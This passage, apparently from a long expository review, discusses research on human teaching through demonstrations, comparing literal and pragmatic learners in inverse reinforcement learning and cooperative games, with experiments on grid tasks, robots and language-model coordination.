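Going up first is also a good start for someone who wants Y, so she could end at X after a single mistake. Going left first and then entering X would take two mistakes. The left-then-up path is therefore better evidence that the demonstrator wants X. With α = 1, the model gives this path only a slightly higher probability than the other (49 against 47 per cent), but with α = 20 it gives this path 64 per cent and the other 36.

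To prove this in general, let a and b be the probabilities of the two paths, in the order of the table, if she wants X, and let d and c be their probabilities if she wants Y. Then a ≥ b and c > d, so ac > bd. Adding ab to both sides gives a(b + c) > b(a + d), and therefore a/(a + d) > b/(b + c). These fractions are the observer's beliefs in X after each path. Raising them to a positive power α doesn't change which is larger.

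### Clearer routes to a goal

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online for a larger version of this task with three possible goals, and excluded one person for missing data. All participants knew where the reward was. Those in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goals. Those in the "show" group expected a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

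One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Someone heading for the upper goal could go right first, but those steps could also lead to the lower one. Going up first takes no longer and makes the destination clear sooner. Ho and colleagues counted how often people took the clearer path to two of the goals, up to a maximum of three per goal. The average was 1.82 in the show group and 1.05 in the do group (p < 0.001).

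The model predicts no difference between the groups for the goal in the lower right corner, but people in the show group changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 in the do group. Ho and colleagues noticed this pattern only when they looked at the paths. They suggest that people may swerve to signal that they are moving directly towards the goal.

A communicative teacher in the CIRL game has no reason for either habit if the partner watches to the end, because every path into the right goal reveals where that goal is. The participants apparently wanted to make the goal clear before they reached it, or they allowed for a partner who might not pay full attention.

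### Detours over coloured tiles

If a reward depends only on location, entering the goal reveals everything about it. Ho and colleagues' other experiment used a reward that a partner would have to apply somewhere new. Participants moved across a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. Steps themselves carried no penalty, and white tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2), so there were eight possible reward functions.

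Sixty people first practised finding out which colours were safe and using this knowledge on a different grid. They then played one round with each of the eight reward functions, this time knowing which colours were safe. The experimenters also told the show group that a partner would watch their moves without seeing the points and then play on another grid, and that the partner's points would be added to their own. This total is the D + L of the apprenticeship game, although the partner was hypothetical and the experimenters paid everyone as if the partner had done as well as possible.

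Ho and colleagues excluded two people because of missing data, which left 29 in each group. People in the "do" group mostly took efficient routes. Those in the "show" group wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and moved back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
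| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first coloured tile | 82% | 87% |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the groups did not differ in the points they earned (p = 0.80). This is expected, because steps and safe tiles did not reduce the score, so a teacher could add as many detours as she liked and still get the best possible score. The result is good evidence that people use this freedom to inform a partner, but the experiment could not test CIRL's claim that a teacher will give up reward to do so. Longer paths only required more time, and some people took more than 25 steps.

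Ho and colleagues then ran maximum-likelihood IRL on the paths. This standard algorithm infers the reward weights that best explain a demonstration, assuming the demonstrator is simply doing the task. Overall, it inferred weights closer to the true ones from the show group's paths than from the do group's. The same was true of paths generated by the models of showing and doing.

They did, however, restrict the algorithm in a way that may have mattered. It could not give any tile except the goal a positive value. Without this restriction, a literal learner that saw someone circle over orange tiles might well conclude that orange is worth points. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary IRL algorithm can benefit from teaching when its designers have ruled out that mistake. (Milli and Dragan later used the same demonstrations to compare literal and pragmatic learners.)

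### Planning for the task and the observer together

The 2016 model of showing has no term for the demonstrator's own reward, so it cannot represent a person who weighs a clearer lesson against lost points. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) added that term, and *Communication in Action* developed the idea further. Ho and colleagues distinguish instrumental goals, which concern the state of the world, from belief-directed goals, which concern what an observer thinks. Someone who ties a child's shoes as a lesson has both, because she wants the shoes tied and wants the child to learn how.

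In the combined model, the demonstrator receives the following reward at each step:

task reward + κ · (b′(θ) − b(θ))

Here b(θ) and b′(θ) are the observer's belief in the true θ before and after the step, and κ is the weight she puts on informing the observer. She plans ahead as in any other decision problem, except that she keeps track of the observer's belief as well as her own position. Her best action can change when she returns to the same tile, because the observer has learned something since her last visit. The model can therefore explain why people repeat themselves. It can also handle actions with uncertain results, which the 2016 model could not do because it used a fixed list of paths.

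If later steps count in full, the gains in belief along a path add up to the final belief minus the initial one. κ is then the number of points that the demonstrator would give up to move an observer from no belief in the truth to certainty. In their simulations of the tile task, Ho and colleagues set κ to 10, and the observer started with a belief of 1/8 in each reward function. Without discounting, convincing the observer completely would have been worth 8.75 points. The simulated demonstrator would have stepped on four dangerous tiles to do this if every other way lost more points.

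In a CIRL game, the learner's later reward would replace the belief term. The two models agree if that reward rises in proportion to the learner's belief in the truth.

Ho and colleagues fitted the combined model to each person in the tile task, with and without the belief term. Adding the belief term greatly improved the fit for the show group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not significantly for the do group (p = 0.15). The improvement can't be explained by people in the show group just moving more randomly, because the model without the belief term could also produce random behaviour and still fitted their paths worse.

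### What observers gain

The tile task produced 464 demonstrations, eight from each of 58 people. In the 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed the demonstrations to new participants, each of whom watched one and judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous. Half of the observers read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The experimenters gave this message as often with demonstrations from the do group, for which it was false, as with the others.

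Demonstrations from the show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, and the instruction multiplied them by 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 75 per cent of the time would be right 82 per cent of the time with a demonstration from the show group and 77 per cent with the instruction alone. Each raised observers' confidence by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

How the demonstrator behaved therefore mattered more than whether the observer knew it was teaching, much as in the simulated cooking games of Malik and colleagues. Telling observers that the demonstrator was teaching had a small effect that was only just statistically significant. There was no sign that this instruction helped more when it was true, although pragmatic interpretation is supposed to work because the demonstrator really is teaching.

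Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to a simulated observer that did not know whether it was being taught and had to infer this as well. The final probability it assigned to the demonstrator trying to inform it was, on average, only 0.09 higher for the show group than for the do group. Demonstrations by people teaching on a grid do contain signs of their intention, but these would be hard for a machine to detect.

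Signs outside the task, such as eye contact or a few words, can make the intention to teach much more obvious. *Communication in Action* applies the model to earlier experiments with children that used such signs. In one, by Butler and Markman (2012), an adult who was tidying up put an unfamiliar block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds later explored similar blocks more, and tried harder to pick up paperclips with them, if the adult had first said "Look, watch this". When the adult placed the block deliberately but without addressing the child, the children explored no more than when the adult seemed to drop it by accident.

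Ho and colleagues explain this as pragmatic interpretation. Putting the block on the paperclips did not help the adult tidy up, so a literal observer would treat it as a slip or a whim. A child who thinks the adult is teaching can better explain it as an attempt to show her that the block is magnetic. She can then be more confident that blocks of this kind are magnetic.

### When a clearer lesson costs points

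*Communication in Action* also includes a task in which teaching lowers the player's score. Players earned 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried the player two tiles instead of one, so the player could jump over a red tile. The jumpers were strong in some rounds, working three quarters of the time, and weak in others, working a quarter of the time.

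Eighty people played 16 rounds each, and always knew whether their jumpers were strong or weak. The 41 people in the show group also had to convey this to a partner, who would watch their moves and then say which kind the jumpers were. Demonstrators would gain 50 points if the partner was right and lose 50 if not, a difference of 100 points, so each percentage point added to the partner's chance of being right was worth 1 point to the demonstrator.

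A demonstrator can show how jumpers work by stepping off them repeatedly in a safe place while the observer counts how often they succeed. She can also try to jump over a red tile. With a strong jumper, she has a one in four chance of landing on red, for an expected loss of 2.5 points, compared with 7.5 points for a weak one. The observer learns more from this risky jump than from a safe one only by considering the demonstrator's reasons as well as counting successes, because someone with weak jumpers would be unlikely to take the risk.

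People in the show group made 0.71 more jumps per round than those in the do group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Simulated demonstrators who planned for an observer that only counts successes jumped more often than those who were only doing the task, but they did not take more risks. The participants' risky jumps therefore suggest that they expected the observer to think about their intentions.

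This comes closer than the tile task to testing whether teachers sacrifice reward. People more often took an action that loses points, at least on average, when a partner could learn from it. But Ho and colleagues measured jumps and risky jumps, and we can't tell from those how many points the teachers gave up. Some grids were designed so that jumping was a good route anyway if the jumpers were strong.

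The jumper task also could not show whether people weigh the benefit of teaching against the points they lose by doing it. An extra step lost them 1 point and the partner's answer decided 100, so almost any informative detour was worthwhile. The task had no case like the office-supplies teacher with θ = 0.445, who does better by not teaching.

Another 320 people watched the recordings. Ho and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 2.31 times as high with demonstrations from the show group as with those from the do group. If observers of the do group were right 75 per cent of the time, observers of the show group would be right 87 per cent of the time, a gain worth 12 points to the demonstrator. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to inform them made no difference this time. Ho and colleagues suggest that this information had little to add because there were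 only two possible answers instead of eight.

### Beyond the grid

In all three tasks, people taught an absent human partner on a small grid, with no reactions to guide them. They also could not use words, and *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that language is more likely than demonstrations to convey nuance.

Teaching also changes how people perform a skill that takes years to learn. *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching* compared how experts played when teaching a technique and when performing expressively. The pianists exaggerated the technique they were teaching, instead of just slowing down or exaggerating everything. One would expect this selectiveness from someone choosing what to convey, but the study does not establish how much it helps pupils.

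Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, found a similar tendency in how people choose examples. They asked people to make necklaces that would teach a learner certain patterns, which the learner could recombine in new necklaces. The 151 participants in the first experiment made simpler necklaces than those picked at random from all necklaces containing the patterns. A model that, like the one for showing, favours examples with few alternative interpretations reproduced this preference. In a second experiment, with 295 people, simplicity was beneficial.

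### Teaching a machine

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to test whether a pragmatic robot's advantage in their simulated cooking games would hold with real people. Twelve participants worked with two virtual robots, one that modeled the person as a communicative teacher and one that modeled the person as an expert. The person and the robot had only two turns each, so the person could not finish the dish alone. The robot moved first on each turn, and the person could see its choice before making her own.

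The participants knew which robot they were working with. Malik and colleagues described one as a "student" that expected to be taught, and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. Each person cooked four times with each robot. The experimenters chose the recipe at random from two, three, four or five possible ones and told the participant which to make.

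Overall, the pairs with the pragmatic robot succeeded only marginally more often (p = 0.08). The difference was significant with five recipes but not clear with two, three or four. Participants' preference for the pragmatic robot was more decisive than its advantage in success. Ten of the twelve chose it over the other robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

Many participants said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots. One explained that she always picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If this is typical, people may teach by default, even when they know that the robot is designed to learn from expert demonstrations. This would also explain how a pragmatic robot could have an advantage, since people would be teaching both robots but only the pragmatic one would interpret their actions as teaching.

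But the evidence for this is thin. It consists of what people said about their own behaviour, and nobody cooked without a learner for comparison. With five recipes, each robot had only twelve attempts. The word "student" may also have made people more patient with the pragmatic robot or more inclined to like it. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary, noting that the short task may have made teaching easy and that ten of the twelve participants had a technical background.

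Later research suggests that how people demonstrate depends on how the machine behaves. Dallas and colleagues reviewed several studies in which the robot learned nothing during the lesson, but its gaze, responsiveness or scripted movements made it seem to be learning. People still exaggerated their actions, changed their demonstrations and adjusted their timing. In another study in the review, people attached more importance to giving the robot varied examples when it moved to a new position between demonstrations than when it stayed where it was. By contrast, people who had to provide all their demonstrations before learning began tended to repeat themselves.

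These results partly support the game's model of a communicative teacher, because people adapt their demonstrations to what they think the learner knows. But they judge this by what they can see, and a robot's appearance may not reflect what it has learned. A teacher who responds to a robot's attentive gaze may therefore give the best response to what the robot appears to know instead of what it has learned.

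Wanting to teach a machine is also not enough to do it well. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) asked 32 people with no background in robotics to teach a simulated arm to move to a target. The experimenters chose a series of positions, and the participants drew the force that the arm should apply in each. During the training phase, half of the participants saw the ideal force next to their own after each demonstration.

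Over eight rounds of training, the error in what the robot learned fell by about 69 per cent for the people who received this guidance. It did not fall for the others, although after each phase everyone saw the robot perform what it had learned. Across this experiment and a similar one with a physical robot, the guided group's improvement lasted after the guidance ended and extended to a movement they had not trained on.

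The participants here lacked accuracy. The best lesson was the correct force, so the study provides little evidence about whether people choose communicative demonstrations over expert ones. It does bear on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' prediction that experienced users will learn to optimise their demonstrations for the machine, because practice and seeing the results were not enough to make people better teachers in this task.

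People may also not know what a robot needs to see. *Interactively learning behavior trees from imperfect human demonstrations* describes 20 people who showed a robot how to put rubbish in a bin. The experimenters asked them to vary their demonstrations. Five did not deliberately vary them, because they forgot or did not know what to vary. Nine changed how they grasped or released the rubbish, but only four included the lid of the bin, which would matter to a robot that later found the bin closed.

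Finally, people take detours for reasons unrelated to teaching. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, collected demonstrations from 40 non-experts who remotely controlled a robot to add toppings to ice cream. The demonstrations were often inefficient, partly because the controls led to errors and partly because people were exploring. A detour is easy to recognise as deliberate on a grid with four possible moves, but with a robot arm that the demonstrator has never used before, it may only mean that she is still learning how the arm works.

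## What happens when the learner misjudges whether it is being taught?

When a person makes an unexpected detour, a learner can see a message in it when it was an accident, or miss the message when it was deliberate. Milli and Dragan compared these errors to find out whether a designer who doesn't know how people will behave is safer assuming that they are teaching or that they aren't.

### Four pairings

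The person is either an expert or a communicative teacher, and the learner is either literal or pragmatic. Write U for the payoff that a pair earns together. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where both players share the payoff,

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(expert, literal) ≥ U(expert, pragmatic)

The proof takes one line for each inequality, and each line changes only one member of the pair:

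- The pragmatic learner is the best response to the teacher, so the literal learner can't earn more with her.
- The teacher improves on what an expert achieves with a literal learner, so the literal learner earns at least as much with her as with the expert.
- The literal learner is the best response to the expert, so the pragmatic learner can't earn more with her.

The second line requires only that the teacher do no worse than an expert would, not that she find the best demonstration. The payoff can be the total reward, as in CIRL, or how accurately the learner infers the reward.

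A pragmatic learner with an expert therefore never gets more reward than a literal learner with a teacher. Milli and Dragan conclude that literal interpretation is more robust to a wrong assumption about the person.

### Which mistake loses more?

The literal learner is the better choice for a designer who cares only about the worst case, because both learners do worst with an expert and the literal one earns at least as much with her. Any other designer needs to know how much the wrong learner would lose with each kind of person. The ranking compares the two mistakes across pairs with different people, and the designer can't choose the person. It doesn't determine the loss with each kind of person, as some invented payoffs show.

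| | With a communicative teacher | With an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic learner | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Literal learner | 0.8 | 0.7 |

These numbers are consistent with the ranking. A learner gains 0.2 by correctly assuming that the person is teaching, and loses only 0.1 by wrongly assuming this. If the person is a teacher with probability p, the pragmatic learner earns 0.6 + 0.4p on average and the literal learner earns 0.7 + 0.1p. The pragmatic learner therefore does better when p exceeds 1/3.

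If 0.8 becomes 0.95 and 0.6 becomes 0.2, the ranking still holds, but the gain is only 0.05 and the loss is 0.5, so the pragmatic learner is better only if p exceeds about 0.91. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A designer has to estimate the gain and the loss for the task, along with the proportion of people who teach.

### When real people did the teaching

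Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on recordings from the tile experiment, in which one group of people just did the task and another showed a partner which colours were safe. After each demonstration, a simulated learner guessed which of the eight reward functions was true. The literal learner assumed that the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational and just doing the task. The pragmatic learner assumed the combined model of Ho and colleagues, in which the demonstrator also values increasing a literal observer's belief in the true reward function.

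When these same models generated the demonstrations, the pragmatic learner was more accurate with teachers than the literal learner, as the theory requires. But when real people tried to teach, the literal learner did slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic learner did worst with people who were just doing the task. On this evidence, a designer would choose the literal learner for both groups.

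The result is consistent with the proof, which starts by assuming that the teacher behaves as the pragmatic learner expects, because real teachers evidently didn't behave that way. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the show group hadn't really been teaching, and compared how well the two models fitted each person. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the people asked to teach, whereas the model of doing the task was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of those only asked to do it.

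In a simulated population where only 70 per cent of people followed the teaching model, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

People might also switch between teaching and doing within a single demonstration. Milli and Dragan represented this with a mixture model in which each step follows the teaching model with probability α and the doing model otherwise. The best single α for the whole show group was 0.5, and the pragmatic learner was still right 97 per cent of the time with people simulated at that value. But individuals differed widely, and when each simulated person had the α that best fitted a real person, accuracy again fell to 90 per cent.

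This variation explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic learner with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real people must therefore depart from the teaching model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan did not identify. The pragmatic learner makes more assumptions that such departures could violate. Its model of the teacher contains the literal learner's whole model of an expert, plus assumptions about how much the teacher values informing the learner and how reliably she acts on that.

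The evidence comes from one small grid task. The reanalysis measured only whether each learner guessed the entire reward function correctly, not how much reward it would have earned.

Human observers of the same recordings did not show the pragmatic learner's weakness when Ho and colleagues wrongly told them the demonstrator was teaching. People who are told this can still judge the demonstration for themselves, whereas the simulated learner applied its teaching model to every demonstration.

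A learner can also recognise that someone is trying to inform it but misjudge how much she expects it to infer. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulates this in a game where a speaker uses one or two words to pick out one of five pictures of coloured shapes. One speaker chose her words for a literal listener, while the other chose hers for a pragmatic listener and tended to say less.

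The pragmatic listener always assumed it was hearing the first speaker. When it was, it chose the right picture 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for a literal listener. When it was hearing the terser speaker instead, it still did slightly better than the literal listener, at 81.2 against 80.5 per cent. This kind of misjudgement did little harm, but both speakers were choosing words to be understood, unlike an expert who ignores the learner.

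### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Giving the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people is an obvious remedy, but it did not improve the learner's guesses about the reward when Milli and Dragan tried it. Their mixture model did predict the show group's steps far better than either pure model did.

A small example proves that one model can be better than another at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring the reward behind it. Suppose a person wants either A or B and can take one of three routes. The learner has nine recorded demonstrations and two models of how people choose.

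| Route | Times taken by someone who wants A | Times taken by someone who wants B | First model's probabilities (A, B) | Second model's probabilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

The first model matches the recorded frequencies exactly and assigns the nine route choices four times the probability that the second model does. If the learner starts with even odds and infers what each person wanted, routes 1 and 3 reveal the answer under both models, so only route 2 matters. After seeing route 2, a learner using the first model still has even odds, while one using the second gives B a probability of 2/3. B was the right answer in two cases out of three.

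The probability that each model assigns to the three right answers together is (1/2)³ = 1/8 for the first and (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27 for the second, which is higher. (Milli and Dragan print a cube in place of the last square. That would reverse the comparison, but the corrected figure supports their claim.)

The second model does better here because its error compensates for the learner's incorrect starting probabilities. Six of the nine demonstrations came from people who wanted B, but the learner started with even odds. If it had started with a probability of 2/3 for B, the first model would have given better inferences. Incorrect starting probabilities can't explain what went wrong in the tile experiment, where everyone demonstrated all eight reward functions once, so equal starting probabilities were correct.

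Even if the learner has the correct odds that it is being taught, it can infer the wrong reward when both models of behaviour are imperfect. A model may predict most steps well because it captures habits that people have regardless of what they want, such as hesitating at the start. If it predicts the few steps that depend on the reward badly, the learner will still infer the wrong reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how large the error in the inferred reward can become when the model of the person is slightly wrong. In the worst case, it can be very large however small the model's error. For any recorded demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true θ is very far from the one the learner infers. The construction is contrived,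 because it changes her behaviour at exactly the recorded actions.

They also prove a more encouraging result. If people's choices respond smoothly enough to the reward, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · average difference between the model and the person

KL divergence measures the difference, and c is a positive number that depends on the smoothness of the choices. The condition (strong log-concavity) excludes people whose preferences reverse. If raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make her more likely to choose vanilla. A teacher using an arbitrary code could violate this condition, for instance by making the same gesture for a plate worth 0 or 5 points but not for one worth 3.

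Hong and colleagues ran experiments in grid tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, using both simulated biases and human data, and found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. Their bound is compatible with the nine demonstrations above because a more accurate model lowers the limit on the error in the reward, but the actual error can still rise while staying under that limit.

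Milli and Dragan suggest using simpler learners, which people may find easier to understand and therefore to teach. This would improve the demonstrations without requiring the learner to recognise them as teaching.

### Does a pragmatic learner leave people more control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot's sensitivity to the person's behaviour is an advantage. They argue that "regardless of modeling accuracy", a pragmatic robot responds more strongly than a literal one to what people do, which gives them more influence over the outcome.

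Their evidence doesn't cover people who are not teaching, because they never pair the pragmatic robot with an expert. We can work out what would happen in that pairing from the rewards they give for the block-building game. In its limiting form, the pragmatic robot assumes a perfectly rational teacher, so it treats a block at the side as proof of the first shape, which needs both new blocks there, and a block on top as proof of the second.

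An expert who wants the second shape is equally likely to start in either place. If she starts at the side, the pragmatic robot completes the first shape, and the pair earns 0 points instead of 2. The table gives the average points for all four pairs, assuming the robot's initial belief in the first shape matches how often people want it.

| Pair | Initial belief 0.3 | Initial belief 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
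| Pragmatic robot and teacher | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Literal robot and teacher | 1.40 | 1.98 |
| Literal robot and expert | 1.40 | 1.98 |
| Pragmatic robot and expert | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The same game can favour either robot, depending on what people usually want. With an initial belief of 0.3, the pragmatic robot gains 0.6 points if the person is teaching and loses 0.1 if she isn't, so it is the better choice once the chance that she is teaching exceeds 1/7. With an initial belief of 0.01, it gains 0.02 and loses 0.97, so it is better only if at least 98 per cent of people teach.

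The comparison changes again if the robot's initial belief is wrong. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.01 to a person wanting the first shape, but half of all people want it. The literal robot always builds the second shape and averages 1 point with either kind of person. The pragmatic robot averages 2 points with teachers and 1.5 with experts, so it does better even with people who aren't teaching.

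This is consistent with the ranking, because a robot with a mistaken initial belief is not best-responding to anyone. Milli and Dragan's proof assumes that the learner can be wrong only about how people behave, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac worry about a robot that is also wrong about what people want. The case for pragmatic interpretation is considerably stronger for such a robot.

Even then, more control doesn't guarantee a better outcome. The expert who wants the second shape could always get it from the pragmatic robot by starting on top. But she doesn't care where she starts, and doesn't know that the robot treats her starting point as a clue to which shape she wants, so she gets the wrong shape half the time.

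### Red and blue buttons

Even a learner that correctly recognises teaching can misunderstand the lesson. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a red or a blue button to make a robot pick up a red or a blue object. Whether the robot takes the blue button to mean the blue object or the red one, she should press it when she wants that object, and the robot should keep interpreting it that way. Both conventions are equilibria, and under either one she always gets the object she wants.

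If she uses one convention and the robot uses the other, the robot always picks up the wrong object. A robot that ignored the buttons and chose at random would be right half the time. Making the players more rational doesn't help, since both already respond perfectly to the partner they expect.

People often solve such problems by converging on an option that stands out, called a focal point. For the buttons, that is presumably the convention in which the colours match. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's game, the focal point comes from expert behaviour. A block at the side comes to mean the first shape because placing it there is the only good opening for an expert who wants that shape.

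This works when the task favours some actions over others. But pressing a button achieves nothing until the robot responds, so an expert acting alone would have no reason to prefer either colour. The players then need something other than the rewards to guide them, and it has to stand out to both.

Machines and people do not always find the same things salient. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The players could not communicate, and in one version they had to try to match each other's answers. The measure of success was the probability that two randomly chosen players would agree, adjusted for the number of options.

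When asked simply to pick an answer, the models agreed more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, the models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. People often converged on culturally familiar answers. The models relied more on cues such as list order, and they favoured central options on the Nottingham questions.

More reasoning did not help. One model produced increasingly elaborate arguments for rules such as choosing the first item, even though the experimenters had shuffled the list. Asking instead for the answer most culturally relevant to people raised the models' agreement to the human level or above.

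These scores measure how well models coordinate with one another, which is a different skill from coordinating with a person. For example, two robots that both took the blue button to mean red would agree perfectly but bring a person the wrong object.

### Starting out uncertain

A learner doesn't have to commit to one convention in advance. *From partners to populations* (2021) models people who begin uncertain about what a partner's words mean, adapt to that partner as they talk, and carry some of what they learn over to new partners. The paper is about language, but the same idea applies to the buttons.

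Suppose a robot starts as if it had met ten people, nine of whom used matching colours. When a new person presses blue, it brings her the blue object. If she rejects it and takes the red one, the robot learns that she uses the opposite convention, and it can bring her the right object from then on. Its confidence that the next person will use matching colours falls only from 9/10 to 9/11, because one unusual partner is weak evidence about everyone else.

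The same approach can handle doubt about whether someone is teaching at all. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues mention observers who reason jointly about what a demonstrator believes and whether she means to communicate it. In the park example, let q be the learner's probability that the person is teaching. If she stays on the pavement, Bayes' rule gives

P(grass is forbidden) = 2/(3 − q)

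The probability that grass is forbidden is 2/3 for a literal learner, 4/5 for one that considers teaching as likely as not, and 1 for a pragmatic learner. Let q be the probability the learner assigns to being taught. If the short cut gains 5 points when grass is allowed and loses 2 when it is forbidden, the learner should stay off the lawn once q exceeds 1/5. If q is accurate and both models of behaviour are right, a learner that uses q earns at least as much on average as one that always assumes it is being taught or always assumes it is not.

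Those conditions are hard to meet. The mixture model in the tile reanalysis, which also allowed for people who taught only part of the time, did not improve the learner's guesses. Single demonstrations on the grid contained only faint signs of whether the person was teaching. Repeated interaction with feedback should make it easier for the learner to tell what kind of partner it has.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models released in 2025 could learn how reliably two speakers' omissions indicated what they wanted. The speakers gave instructions for building with coloured blocks, and sometimes left out the colour or the number. The natural inference is that the missing detail is the same as for the previous structure. This was always correct for one speaker but in only 4 out of 12 cases for the other, so her omissions were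 poor evidence of what she wanted.

After each attempt, the model was shown the intended structure. In the first experiment, it also rated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 4. On the incomplete instructions, confidence was lower with the unreliable speaker by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 0.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5. On the complete instructions, each model's confidence was the same for both speakers, as it should have been.

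In the second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question deducted 5. A model that asked and then built correctly netted 5 points, so guessing was better only if its chance of being right was above 75 per cent. The best strategy was to trust the reliable speaker and ask the other one a question.

| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Structures built correctly |
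|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this strategy. GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest change in confidence, yet it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it. Claude asked the unreliable speaker only one more question on average.

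Bila and colleagues compared the models with people who had done the confidence-rating version of the task. Forty of them, half of the sample, had typed at least one question, even though nobody answered. They typed questions on 37.1 per cent of trials with the unreliable speaker and 27.5 per cent with the reliable one.

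## What does the distinction change in practice for robots and AI assistants?

Literal and pragmatic learners both try to infer what the teacher wants. A robot trained by behavioural cloning instead fits a rule from situations to actions, so it copies any detours the teacher made for clarity.

In the experiment with coloured tiles, people who were showing a partner which colours were safe wandered over several of them on the way to the goal. A robot that infers reward can learn from this which colours are safe, then head straight for the goal on a new grid. A robot that only copies the actions will repeat the wandering and may never reach the goal. Suppose the teacher steps back and forth between two orange tiles to show that orange is safe, going back from the second tile twice and continuing to the goal the third time. A robot that copies her most frequent action at each tile will always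 go back from the second tile, so it will never reach the goal.

Many robots also take the last few moments into account, which helps with this problem. But a data set that mixes people who are teaching with people who are just doing the task creates another problem. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learns from recordings of very uneven quality. According to the paper, naive training on such data averages the different strategies together and produces poor results.

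### What to ask of demonstrators

Some informative behaviour is good for a clone. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a clone can match its demonstrations closely and still fail if they don't cover the situations it meets when it acts. Demonstrators can therefore help by varying the situation instead of the way they act in it. For example, someone who wants a robot to know about the cupboard with the backup coffee could start with an empty tin. Opening the cupboard is then efficient, so the clone can safely copy it. If she opens the cupboard when the tin has plenty of coffee, the clone may open it every morning. Cakmak and Lopes's simulated teacher took the safer approach of choosing where to start and then acting optimally.

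In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) measured two qualities of demonstrations. Action consistency is high when the demonstrator does similar things in similar positions, and state diversity is high when the positions vary widely. One person demonstrated three tasks 100 times with each of three methods: guiding the robot arm by hand, using a virtual-reality controller, and using a joystick-like device. Guiding by hand gave more consistent actions, while the two controllers gave more varied positions. Both qualities were associated with better data. Mixing a few hand-guided demonstrations with virtual-reality ones improved performance by 20 per cent on average over any single method.

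A teacher who moves back and forth for clarity would make her actions less consistent, and one who varies the starting position would make the states more diverse. But Li and colleagues compared control devices and did not compare teaching a task with simply doing it, so how much harm deliberate detours do is unknown.

The right instructions for people giving demonstrations therefore depend on the algorithm. They should perform the task exactly as the robot should perform it if the robot will copy them, but they can go out of their way to show what matters if it will infer a reward. A sentence of instruction may not be enough, though, since many participants in Malik and colleagues' cooking study said they behaved much the same with a robot that expected teaching and one that expected an expert.

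Giving teachers feedback has worked better. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) reports two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, in which participants struggled to give effective demonstrations. Evaluation and feedback made their teaching about 169 to 180 per cent more efficient than unguided teaching. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) used machine teaching to guide novices, who gave only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89 per cent on the skill they practised and by 70 per cent on skills they had not seen in training.

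### How to label the recordings

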